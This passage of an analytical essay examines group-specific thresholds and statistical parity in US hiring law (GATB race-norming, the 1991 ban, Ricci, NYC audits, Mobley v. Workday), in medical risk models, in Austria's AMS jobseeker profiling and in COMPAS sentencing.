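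A lender in the United States cannot freely choose a threshold for each race or sex, and outside mortgage lending it often does not know applicants' race. It can know applicants' ages and set thresholds by age, within the limits that protect elderly applicants. It could also easily set thresholds by neighbourhood, because it has every applicant's address, but their legality is less certain. For race and sex, US lenders therefore mostly cannot use the procedure that Dwork and colleagues propose as an alternative to a shared classifier, even where it would improve their predictions.

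## Hiring

In the 1980s, US public employment offices in effect used group-specific thresholds nationwide. They referred job seekers to employers partly on the basis of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a government test of cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor ability. On average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. The US Employment Service, which ran the test, feared that this gap would deter employers from using the test, so it gave local offices tables for ranking applicants within their own racial group.

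By the late 1980s, 40 states had introduced the system in at least one office, according to the National Academies' *The VG-GATB Program*. Most of these offices added it to their old procedures.

### Percentiles within racial groups

The office first turned an applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then converted each score into a percentile by comparing it with the scores of workers from the same racial group. There were three comparison groups, for Black people, Hispanic people and everyone else. Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, gives the results for a raw score of 300 in a job family that included many skilled jobs:

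| Applicant's group | Percentile for a raw score of 300 |
|---|---|
| Black | 79 |
| Hispanic | 62 |
| Other | 38 |

Offices referred the applicants with the highest percentiles first, so the conversion had the same effect as a separate threshold for each group. In another job family, a Black applicant needed a raw score of 283 to reach the 70th percentile and a white applicant needed 327, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. About 30% of each comparison group scores above its own 70th percentile, so an office that referred everyone above that point would refer roughly equal shares of each group, provided its applicants resembled the comparison groups.

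Applicants for a particular job often did not resemble the people whose scores the percentiles were based on. To see how much this mattered, a U.S. National Research Council committee applied the percentiles to people already working in 72 jobs. It set each job's cutoff so that half of the nonminority workers passed. In the median job, 55% of the minority workers passed.

Employers saw the percentiles but not the applicants' race, and could easily assume that two people with the same percentile had done equally well on the test. Applicants did not know that the comparison groups differed, which the committee called deceptive. When the Justice Department learned of the practice, it threatened to sue for reverse discrimination. In 1986, the department and the Employment Service agreed that the system would not expand until the committee had reviewed it.

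### Weak prediction and wrongful rejection

The committee reported in 1989 that the test predicted job performance only modestly, with an estimated average correlation of 0.3 between scores and performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For about 90% of the jobs studied, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4. With a correlation of 0.3, someone who scores at the 16th percentile has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, and someone at the 84th percentile has a 62% chance.

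The committee then estimated what would happen if offices referred 20% of majority applicants. It did this once assuming that a given score predicts the same performance in every group, and once assuming, based on a small number of studies, that the test slightly overpredicts how well Black workers will do.

| Assumption | Ranking used | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with performance |
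|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction in each group | Raw scores | 4% | 0.22 |
| Same prediction in each group | Within-group percentiles | 20% | 0.20 |
| Slight overprediction | Raw scores | 3% | 0.23 |
| Slight overprediction | Within-group percentiles | 18% | 0.18 |

Near parity reduced the test's predictive power by about a tenth or a fifth. The committee considered this loss trivial for an employer who hires one applicant in three, but more serious for one who has 10 or 20 good candidates for every job.

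Wrongful rejections were the committee's main reason for adjusting scores. To illustrate the problem, the committee used data on 91 white and 45 Black carpenters, comprising their test scores and their supervisors' ratings of their work. Gottfredson later simulated the effect of raising the Black carpenters' scores.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters, raw scores | Black carpenters, adjusted scores |
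|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass | 60 of 71 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Poor workers who pass | 9 of 20 | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Everyone who passes | 69 of 91 | 13 of 45 | 31 of 45 |

With raw scores, the test rejects 15% of the good white carpenters and half of the good Black carpenters. The adjustment nearly closes that gap, but it passes 12 more poor workers along with the 6 good ones, so the number of mistakes about Black carpenters rises from 13 to 19. Even before the adjustment, 38% of the Black carpenters who passed were poor workers, compared with 13% of the white carpenters. The raw test was unfair to good Black workers by the standard of equal error rates and to white applicants by the standard of calibration, so the two standards conflict in real data.

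### Why near parity treated good workers alike

The committee also considered a smaller adjustment, designed to give equally good workers the same distribution of scores in every group. Suppose scores and performance both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, their correlation is *r*, and a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. If the majority averages 0 on both measures and the minority averages *m* lower on the test, the minority's average performance is only *rm* lower. Among people whose performance is *p*, the average test scores are then

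$$rp \ \text{ in the majority}, \qquad -m + r(p + rm) = rp - (1-r^2)\,m \ \text{ in the minority}$$

The adjustment therefore adds $(1-r^2)m$ to each minority score. With *r* = 0.3 and a gap of one standard deviation, it adds 0.91 standard deviations, while scoring by within-group percentile in effect adds 1. For a test this weak, parity and equal treatment of good workers are almost the same policy. If the test predicted perfectly, the adjustment would be zero.

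With the same figures, a single threshold can exaggerate a difference in base rates. Suppose a good worker is anyone who performs above the majority's average. Half of the majority are good workers, as are 38% of the minority. But if the employer hires everyone who scores above the majority's average on the test, it hires half of the majority and only 16% of the minority. The ratio of minority to majority base rates is 0.76, while the ratio of selection rates is 0.32. Parity would put the minority's selection rate 12 percentage points above its base rate, while the single threshold puts it 22 points below.

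Gottfredson argues that the committee presented a political choice as a scientific finding. She points out that low scorers of every race can be wrongly rejected, but the adjustment helped every Black and Hispanic applicant and nobody else. She adds that dividing workers into good and poor hides differences within each category, and that good white workers tended to outperform good Black workers. These are strong objections to calling the adjustment a correction of errors, because the test made the same kind of error about low scorers in every group.

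Her claim that the committee underestimated the test's validity matters less for the size of the adjustment, because even a correlation of 0.5 would justify three-quarters of the full amount under the committee's standard. A more serious weakness is that almost all the performance data came from supervisors' ratings, according to the National Academies. If supervisors rated Black workers unfairly, the real difference in performance was smaller than the recorded difference.

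The committee recommended keeping score adjustments, and suggested that offices refer anyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted ranking. In its example, an employer with two vacancies asks to see four candidates. Each ranking alone would give four names, and together they give six. Nobody loses a referral, but the employer still has only two jobs, so the employer chooses between the groups instead of the office.

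### The 1991 ban

Congress banned the practice two years later in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, enacted on 21 November according to the EEOC's *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991). The Act made it illegal to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs, or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). Gottfredson writes that the bill's sponsors accepted the ban because they were trying to show that the bill was not a quota bill. In December 1991, the Labor Department told its contractors and grantees to stop adjusting GATB scores by race or ethnicity.

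For those five characteristics, the ban rules out group-specific thresholds on a test. It very probably rules out separate classifiers too, since two applicants who gave the same answers would get different scores because of their race or sex. A model that uses race or sex as an input would be hard to defend even if an employer argued that a model that reads CVs is not a test, because the next provision in the Act makes it illegal for either characteristic to be a motivating factor in an employment decision.

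Age is not on the list. The main federal law on age discrimination protects workers aged 40 and over, and in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court held that the law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. Federal law therefore seems to allow a lower threshold for older applicants, though some state laws also protect younger people. US credit law similarly allows lenders to favour elderly borrowers.

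The Act also provides that its amendments do not affect otherwise lawful affirmative action. The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) defended "expanded certification", in which a state agency adds candidates from underrepresented groups to the list of people it may interview. He argued from the ban's history that Congress had aimed it at race-norming, the practice of changing scores according to race. Expanded certification resembles the committee's proposal to refer people under either ranking, but a state official's opinion does not bind the courts.

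### Choosing a model by its effects

The ban does not mention comparing several group-blind models and picking one with a smaller disparity. The employer then applies the same model and cutoff to everyone, although it chose the model partly because of its effects on racial groups. The closest Supreme Court case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates, a selection-rate ratio of 0.54. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose such a suit. As the National Association of Scholars' *The Score Test Rigging before Ricci* recounts, the majority also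 drew on the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race, reasoning that if an employer cannot adjust scores to reach a racial balance, it should not be able to discard them for that purpose either.

But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Legal scholars disagree about what this means for algorithms. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) warn that correcting a system's results after the fact could raise the same problem as New Haven's decision, and they recommend building fairness in beforehand. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies that an employer may also audit a working system and change it for future applicants. Unlike the firefighters, who had studied for a particular exam and earned their results, future applicants have no claim to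 be judged by the earlier model.

Kim's distinction is persuasive where the old and new models are equally good measures of the job. It is weaker when a developer keeps adding proxies until the selection rates match. In the simulation with hair length, everybody faced the same rule, but it favoured long hair only because more women had it.

Disparate-impact law also gives employers a reason to compare models by group. Bains, a civil rights lawyer, explains that even if a practice is related to the job, a plaintiff can win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity. An employer cannot look for that alternative without measuring each model's effect on each group. If choosing the alternative because of its smaller disparity were always disparate treatment, this rule would require employers to do something illegal.

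### Rankings without a cutoff

Many current hiring tools score or rank candidates, and the recruiter decides how far down the list to go. The vendor therefore does not set a selection rate, and a ranking that passes the four-fifths rule for one recruiter can fail it for another who chooses a different cutoff.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages differ by only 0.2.

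| Share of all applicants selected | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| One in five | 22.8% | 17.2% | 0.76 |
| One in twenty | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |
| One in a hundred | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.59 |

The model is the same in every row, but the ratio falls as the recruiter becomes more selective. The decoupling procedure assumes that one party controls both the scores and the thresholds and can minimize a single joint loss. In hiring, the vendor often controls the scores while the recruiter controls the threshold.

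An employer also has a fixed number of vacancies, so raising one group's selection rate lowers another's. With 100 jobs, the third row means about 60 hires from one group and 40 from the other. The employer would have to move 5 jobs from the first group to the second to pass the four-fifths rule, and 10 to reach parity.

Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, reviewed the public claims of 18 companies that sell assessments of job candidates. A common method was to build a model, test it for differences between groups, remove inputs that contributed to those differences, and retrain it.

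Job candidates assessed by the company pymetrics played short games meant to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. The client's successful employees played them too, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish those employees from other players. The company tested different models on people whose race and sex it knew, looking for one that predicted well and passed the four-fifths rule. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an audit that pymetrics funded, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that the code did what the company claimed.

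A model that passes the vendor's test may still fail at a client, because the client has different applicants and may use a different cutoff. The label is also weak. A model trained on current employees learns who resembles the people an employer has already hired and kept, and its training data excludes the people the employer turned away. If the employer overlooked good candidates from one group, the model may overlook them too while still meeting the required ratio. Better labels would take longer to collect and would often be supervisors' ratings, the same kind of evidence the GATB researchers used.

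### Audits in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

If a tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's. If it only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Auditors compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations partly address the problem of subsets, although an auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

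Measuring a ranking at the median can understate the disparity among the top candidates. The ranking in the example above would have a ratio of 0.85 in an audit, but 0.66 if a recruiter interviewed only the top one in twenty. The law also does not require auditors to check whether the people selected do the job well. A tool that ranked one group carefully and the other at random could therefore get a perfect ratio, which is the weakness that Dwork and colleagues found in parity.

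Few employers have published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool assists human judgement enough to be covered. Employers with poor results also have a reason to decide that their tool is not covered.

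Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Language models that read CVs

A recruiter can now ask a general-purpose language model to score or compare CVs without training it on the employer's records. Nobody can then use the decoupling procedure, or even measure the model's accuracy, until the employer has collected some outcomes to use as labels.

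Researchers usually test large language models by changing the name on a CV and keeping everything else the same. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar qualifications, but lower scores to Black men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

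Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two candidates for each of 70 occupations, and swapped the names between the CVs. The models chose the candidate with a woman's name 56.9% of the time. They therefore selected men at 0.76 times the rate of women, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The models also tended to favour whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

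The two results differ in size partly because a forced choice turns a small preference into a decision. Small score differences can matter just as much when a recruiter interviews only the top few candidates. Both studies used models older than those available in late 2026, so their figures may not describe current tools.

Neither study measured whether a tool satisfies parity among real applicants. A model could ignore names and still select unequal shares of men and women if their work histories differed. It could also favour one group's names and still reach parity if that group's CVs were weaker on average. Swapping names tests for something closer to disparate treatment, while comparing selection rates tests for disparate impact.

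A human reviewer may not correct a biased ranking. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates with help from a simulated AI. When the AI was neutral or absent, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favored in up to 90% of cases. A vendor's ranking may therefore largely determine who gets hired, even when recruiters make the final choice.

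### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which sells staff management and recruitment software, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that companies using its screening software rejected him for more than 100 positions. His case may determine how far a vendor is responsible for a ranking that employers act on.

In May 2025, a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday's tools can score, sort and screen applicants, and some employers can switch features on or off, according to the case database Midpage. The judge nevertheless found that the applicants were alike in the relevant respect. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports that she treated the sorting and ranking as a unified policy and said that a ranking could amount to a hiring recommendation.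 Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs (2026).

On 6 March 2026, the judge rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, though two federal appeals courts outside California have held that they cannot. She also dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs revise them (HR Dive, 2026). In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing considers the order a minor step. The court ruled on another motion to dismiss in June, and the law firm Duane Morris notes that this was not a final ruling on the merits either.

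Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". If true, that would be a good answer to a claim that the tools use age directly, but not to a claim about their effects. The revised complaint alleges that the tools used medical leave and gaps in employment, which are often related to illness. To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs will need evidence about selection rates across many employers with different jobs and cutoffs. New York's audits will help little with the main claim because they do not cover age.

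### The federal position in late 2026

Disparate impact is still part of federal employment law, but the government has largely stopped supporting it. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, and only Congress can remove it. As in lending, the government's change of position began with President Trump's order of April 2025.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC to read the law much more narrowly. In its opinion, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be related to the job. Plaintiffs would have to show that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less. The department announced the EEOC's existing guidelines, which contain the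 four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race.

A vendor could argue that its ranking deserves the same presumption as an aptitude test. The vendor would then not have to produce much of the evidence that researchers had to produce for the GATB. But the DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, a group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion legally flawed and risky for employers who rely on it in a published rebuttal.

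Federal agencies have acted on the opinion. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. The EEOC also rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action and now prioritizes disparate treatment in its enforcement plan, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

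The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley in court. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency relied on its own guidance about AI and disparate impact, which it later deleted. Burrows (2026), who chaired the agency when it began this work, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate impact doctrine remains one of the few existing ways to hold automated hiring to account. She says the central question is whether a tool measures what the job requires.

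The government may also have less data in future. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in broad job categories. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports count employees, not applicants, so they cannot be used to calculate selection rates, but they can show where selection rates might be worth investigating.

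### The argument's conditions in hiring

The objection that statistical parity permits careless selection is stronger in hiring than in lending. A careless lender soon loses money to defaults, but a vendor that ranks job candidates may never learn how those hired performed, and New York's audits do not cover this.

It is harder to establish how much job performance employers lose under parity. Base rates probably differ between groups for many jobs, but the records consist largely of ratings and earlier hiring decisions, which may be biased. The GATB figures suggest that when a test predicts poorly, parity lowers performance only slightly and protects many good workers from rejection. If a tool predicted performance much better, parity would lower performance more, and the case for parity as a remedy for wrongful rejection would be weaker.

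There is little evidence that separate classifiers would predict much better. The GATB studies found that test scores correlated somewhat less with job performance for Black workers, and that a shared equation slightly overpredicted their performance. They did not find that high scores predicted good performance in one group and poor performance in another. Separate equations chosen only for accuracy would therefore have lowered Black applicants' predicted performance and widened the gap in referrals. The offices would still have needed group-specific thresholds to equalize selection rates.

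Employers cannot legally set such thresholds by race or sex, and vendors often do not set thresholds at all. Dwork and colleagues' criticism of parity applies to US hiring, but their alternative is therefore mostly unavailable there, with age as the main exception. Employers can still choose among group-blind models, but after *Ricci* and the 2026 opinion they cannot be sure how far they may consider race or sex in that choice.

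## Medicine, public employment services and courts

Doctors, employment offices and courts have all used models that take race or sex as an input. Because the law keeps most US lenders and employers from doing so, these models are an obvious place to look for Dwork and colleagues' alternative in use. The models do treat groups differently, but mostly to predict each group's outcomes more accurately, and hardly any are designed to equalize selection rates.

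### One threshold for diabetes screening

Doctors recommend a diabetes test when a patient's risk is high enough to justify the cost and trouble. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used a national health survey of about 18,000 US adults to compare two models of that risk. The first used only age and body mass index, and the second added race and ethnicity.

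The group-blind model underestimated diabetes risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for white patients. About 2% of the Asian patients it assigned a 1% risk had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5% of the white patients it assigned a 2% risk. Adding family history, waist size, income and other details did not correct these errors.

The researchers set the cost of one test at 1 and the benefit of detecting a case at 70. If *p* is a patient's risk, the expected gain from a test is

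$$70p - 1$$

This is positive when *p* is above 1/70, or about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% that current guidelines imply. A doctor who applies that threshold to the blind score will test white patients who score 2%, for whom the test roughly breaks even, but not Asian patients who score 1%. Testing 1,000 of those Asian patients would find about 20 cases, worth 1,400, at a cost of 1,000. If the score takes race into account, the same threshold gives better decisions in both groups.

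The formula assumes that finding a case is worth the same for everyone, so it stays the same for every group and only the score needs to change. A doctor could make nearly the same decisions by keeping the blind score and using group-specific thresholds, somewhat below 1% for Asian patients and about 2% for white patients. Either way, the share of people who get a test will differ between groups. Testing equal shares would mean testing some people who don't need it or missing others who do.

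The better predictions change few decisions:

| Group | Same recommendation from both models | Average gain per person, as a share of the cost of one test |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | 7.7% |
| White | 93% | 1.6% |
| Hispanic | 96% | 0.05% |
| Black | 97% | 0.04% |

If a test costs $100, including the patient's time, the average gain from splitting across all groups is about $1.50 per person. Most people's risk is far enough from the threshold that correcting the estimate doesn't change their recommendation. Those whose recommendation does change are close to the point where a test's benefit equals its cost. For an Asian patient whose recommendation changes, the average gain is about half the cost of a test. Splitting can therefore improve risk scores much more than it improves decisions.

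Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, defends using race wherever it improves prediction. He argues that doctors need to show only that race helps them estimate a patient's risk from what they can readily observe, not that it causes the illness. He accepts that some patients may object, but thinks they might still agree if the health benefits were large enough. For diabetes screening the benefits are small, so a patient with even a mild objection could reasonably prefer the race-blind score. Coots and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and mention the risks of encouraging belief in biological determinism and reducing trust in medicine.

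### When treatment is scarce

The gains are small because doctors can set the threshold at the break-even point. If a health service could test only the riskiest half of adults, the threshold would rise to about 6%, and everyone near it would benefit from a test. Testing someone with a 5% risk instead of someone with a 7% risk would then lose 70 × 0.02 = 1.4 times the cost of a test. The researchers estimate that the gain to racial minorities from using race would then be about ten times as large.

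Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for other diseases in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. They took three models that doctors already use and made group-blind versions by averaging each person's predicted risk across races. In the last column of the table, one unit is the benefit of correctly treating or detecting one case, before subtracting costs.

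| Decision | Same recommendation with and without race | Gain from using race, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 98% | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people. But if only the riskiest quarter of adults could get statins, Black patients would gain about 80 units per 10,000, and some lower-risk patients in other groups would no longer get them. These estimates assume that the original models are accurate. A race-blind model trained from scratch, with other inputs related to race, might also do better than an averaged one.

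The 2013 heart disease model in that comparison is a clear case of decoupling in everyday use because it has a separate formula for each combination of race (Black or white) and sex. The American Heart Association has since released equations that do not use race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who welcomes the change describes having to guess or ask a patient's race at the end of an otherwise friendly visit because the calculator required it.

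### Race in the kidney equation

US laboratories used to include race when they estimated how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. For the same blood test result, age and sex, the standard equation gave Black patients a higher estimate. Suppose the adjustment adds 16%, and patients can join the transplant waiting list once their estimate falls to 20. If a Black patient and a patient who is not Black both have an unadjusted estimate of 18, the second can join the list, but the Black patient's estimate is raised to 20.9, so that patient has to wait.

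A race-free equation introduced in 2021 has largely replaced the old one. Coots and colleagues attribute the change to a wish to avoid predictions based on race and to concern that the old equation's adjustment for race gave Black patients lower priority for transplants.

Concern about transplants is a strong reason to remove the race adjustment only if the adjustment was inaccurate. If it overstated Black patients' kidney function, removing it ends an unjustified delay. If Black patients did have better kidney function at the same blood test result, the old equation put them in the right place in the queue, and removing the adjustment moves them ahead of equally ill people. The objection to using race at all applies in either case.

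The kidney equation and the diabetes model both adjust the score for race to try to make it more accurate, and both apply the same threshold to everyone. But using race in the diabetes model gets more Asian patients tested, whereas using it in the kidney equation kept some Black patients off the transplant list.

### The Austrian jobseeker model

In 2018, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a model that would estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, examined its documentation. It sorted people into three groups:

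| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above 66% for at least three months' work in the next seven | Less, because they would probably find work anyway |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most |
| Low | Below 25% for at least six months' work in the next two years | Less from the AMS, with supervision by an outside organization |

PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that members of the low group would still have had access to 90–95% of the support measures, but not to expensive specialist training.

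The published model was a logistic regression, which adds up a coefficient for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. Being female had a coefficient of −0.14. If a man had a 67% chance, a woman with the same record would get about 64%, which would move her from the high group to the middle one and bring her more support. Near the lower cutoff, the same deduction could reduce her support. If the long-term model had a similar coefficient, a man with a 27% chance would stay in the middle group, while a woman with the same record would get 24% and drop into the low one.

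The model also counted care duties, but only for women. The head of the AMS said this was because the data showed that such duties had little effect on men's prospects.

The full system had 96 versions, for different prediction periods, lengths of unemployment and kinds of jobseeker. It had separate models for people with complete employment records, people with incomplete ones, young adults, and people with a "migration background". This was decoupling, but it was done to cope with missing data. The cutoffs were the same for everyone, although people under 25 would get full support even if their chances were low. The AMS said it did not use ethnic origin. Allhutter and colleagues reply that migration background is probably correlated with ethnic origin, and that the AMS never explained how it defined "migration background".

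Critics objected that the model learned from a labour market that already discriminated, and could direct help away from the people who faced that discrimination. They argued that more of these people would then stay unemployed, and that their records would train the next version. The AMS replied that the model described the "harsh reality" of the labour market. It also said it had set the cutoffs so that uncertain cases would tend to fall into the middle group, where they would get support.

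The model predicted whether people would find work, but to decide who should get help, the AMS needed to know how much training would improve their chances. The AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people with very good or very poor prospects. The case for giving the low group less depends on that claim, which could be false even if the model predicted employment accurately.

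A separate policy required equal funding for men and women. It was closer to statistical parity than anything in the model, but it ended before the planned national launch.

### Who would have got support

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the version for young adults from its published coefficients. They applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as jobseekers in Vienna in 2014, and kept 30% of them for the main tests. Their results imply these approximate rates in the test group:

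| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least three months' work within seven months | 39% | 30% |
| Model placed in the high group | 21% | 2% |
| Model placed in the middle group, with more support | 79% | 98% |

For these young jobseekers, the system exaggerated women's real advantage, although critics had mostly complained that it gave women lower scores. Among people who did not find work, women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to be in the high group, where they would have missed out on support.

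The result of a selection-rate audit would depend heavily on which outcome the auditor treated as favourable. The ratio is 0.08 for a rating of "high prospects", which fails the four-fifths rule badly, but about 0.81 for getting more support, which passes. Achterhold and colleagues also doubt that parity is the right goal here, because it ignores real differences in people's chances of finding work.

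They then set a separate threshold for each sex to equalize error rates, a method that Hardt and colleagues proposed. This cut the 19-point gap to 4 points. But the model now wrongly placed 11% of all unsuccessful jobseekers in the high group, up from 7%. The method must therefore have closed the gap partly by denying support to more men who needed it, which is another case of levelling down.

The test group had only about 200 people, so these figures are rough. The original model was correct for 67% of them. Only about a third found work within the period, so predicting that nobody would find work would have been correct about as often.

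### Five years in the Austrian courts

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its use became compulsory. It said the law did not clearly authorize this kind of profiling, and that advisers might in some cases just follow the computer's result. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban that December. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), later overturned that ruling, and the case went back to the lower court.

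On 1 September 2025, the lower court sided with the AMS again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court relied on the advisers' power to make the final decision. Advisers had to interview each jobseeker and could correct the model's estimate for factors it left out, such as motivation, debt and housing. The authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

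The AMS won in court too late to save the project. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete its data and development work in 2020, losing an investment of about €2.5 million. The AMS's head, Johannes Kopf, said the ruling showed that the service had acted lawfully, but that it would not revive the system.

The case was about data protection, so it leaves open whether lowering women's scores was sex discrimination. A Finnish tribunal found sex discrimination when a credit company gave men fewer points. Human review would not necessarily resolve this concern, since an adviser who usually accepts the score also accepts the deduction for being a woman.

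### Sex in the COMPAS risk tool

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates from one to ten how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge cited his high COMPAS scores, among other reasons, when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. In 2016 the state's supreme court unanimously upheld the use of COMPAS, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016).

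Loomis argued that he had a right not to be sentenced on the basis of his sex. According to the opinion (FindLaw, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*), the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used sex, because its developer kept the method secret. Loomis said the tool treated sex as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way, then compared each person with others of the same sex.

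Men reoffend more often than women on average, so a model that uses sex to predict accurately will usually give a man a higher score than a woman with the same history. Comparing people within each sex has the opposite effect. Suppose a man and a woman have the same raw score, which is higher than 55% of men's scores and 75% of women's. The man is in the sixth of ten bands for men and the woman is in the eighth for women, so Loomis, as a man, would have benefited from this comparison.

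Scoring people against others of their own sex comes close to statistical parity, as the GATB percentiles did. But a woman with a score of eight will then have a lower risk than a man with the same score, so the scores will not be calibrated across the sexes.

The court accepted the use of sex because it "promotes accuracy", reasoning that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women. That argument fits the method Loomis described better than the one the state described. Under the state's method, a judge who reads a band of eight as the same risk for everyone would overestimate women's risk relative to men's. The court did not decide which method COMPAS used, so its decision does not show whether women or men gained from the tool's use of sex.

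The ruling also did not address equal protection, the most obvious constitutional objection, because Loomis claimed only a violation of due process. He did cite an equal protection case, in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, despite statistics about young men's drinking. The Wisconsin court also found that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

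The court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They can still consider it alongside other evidence, so COMPAS has no fixed threshold at sentencing for either sex, and two judges can give the same score very different weight.
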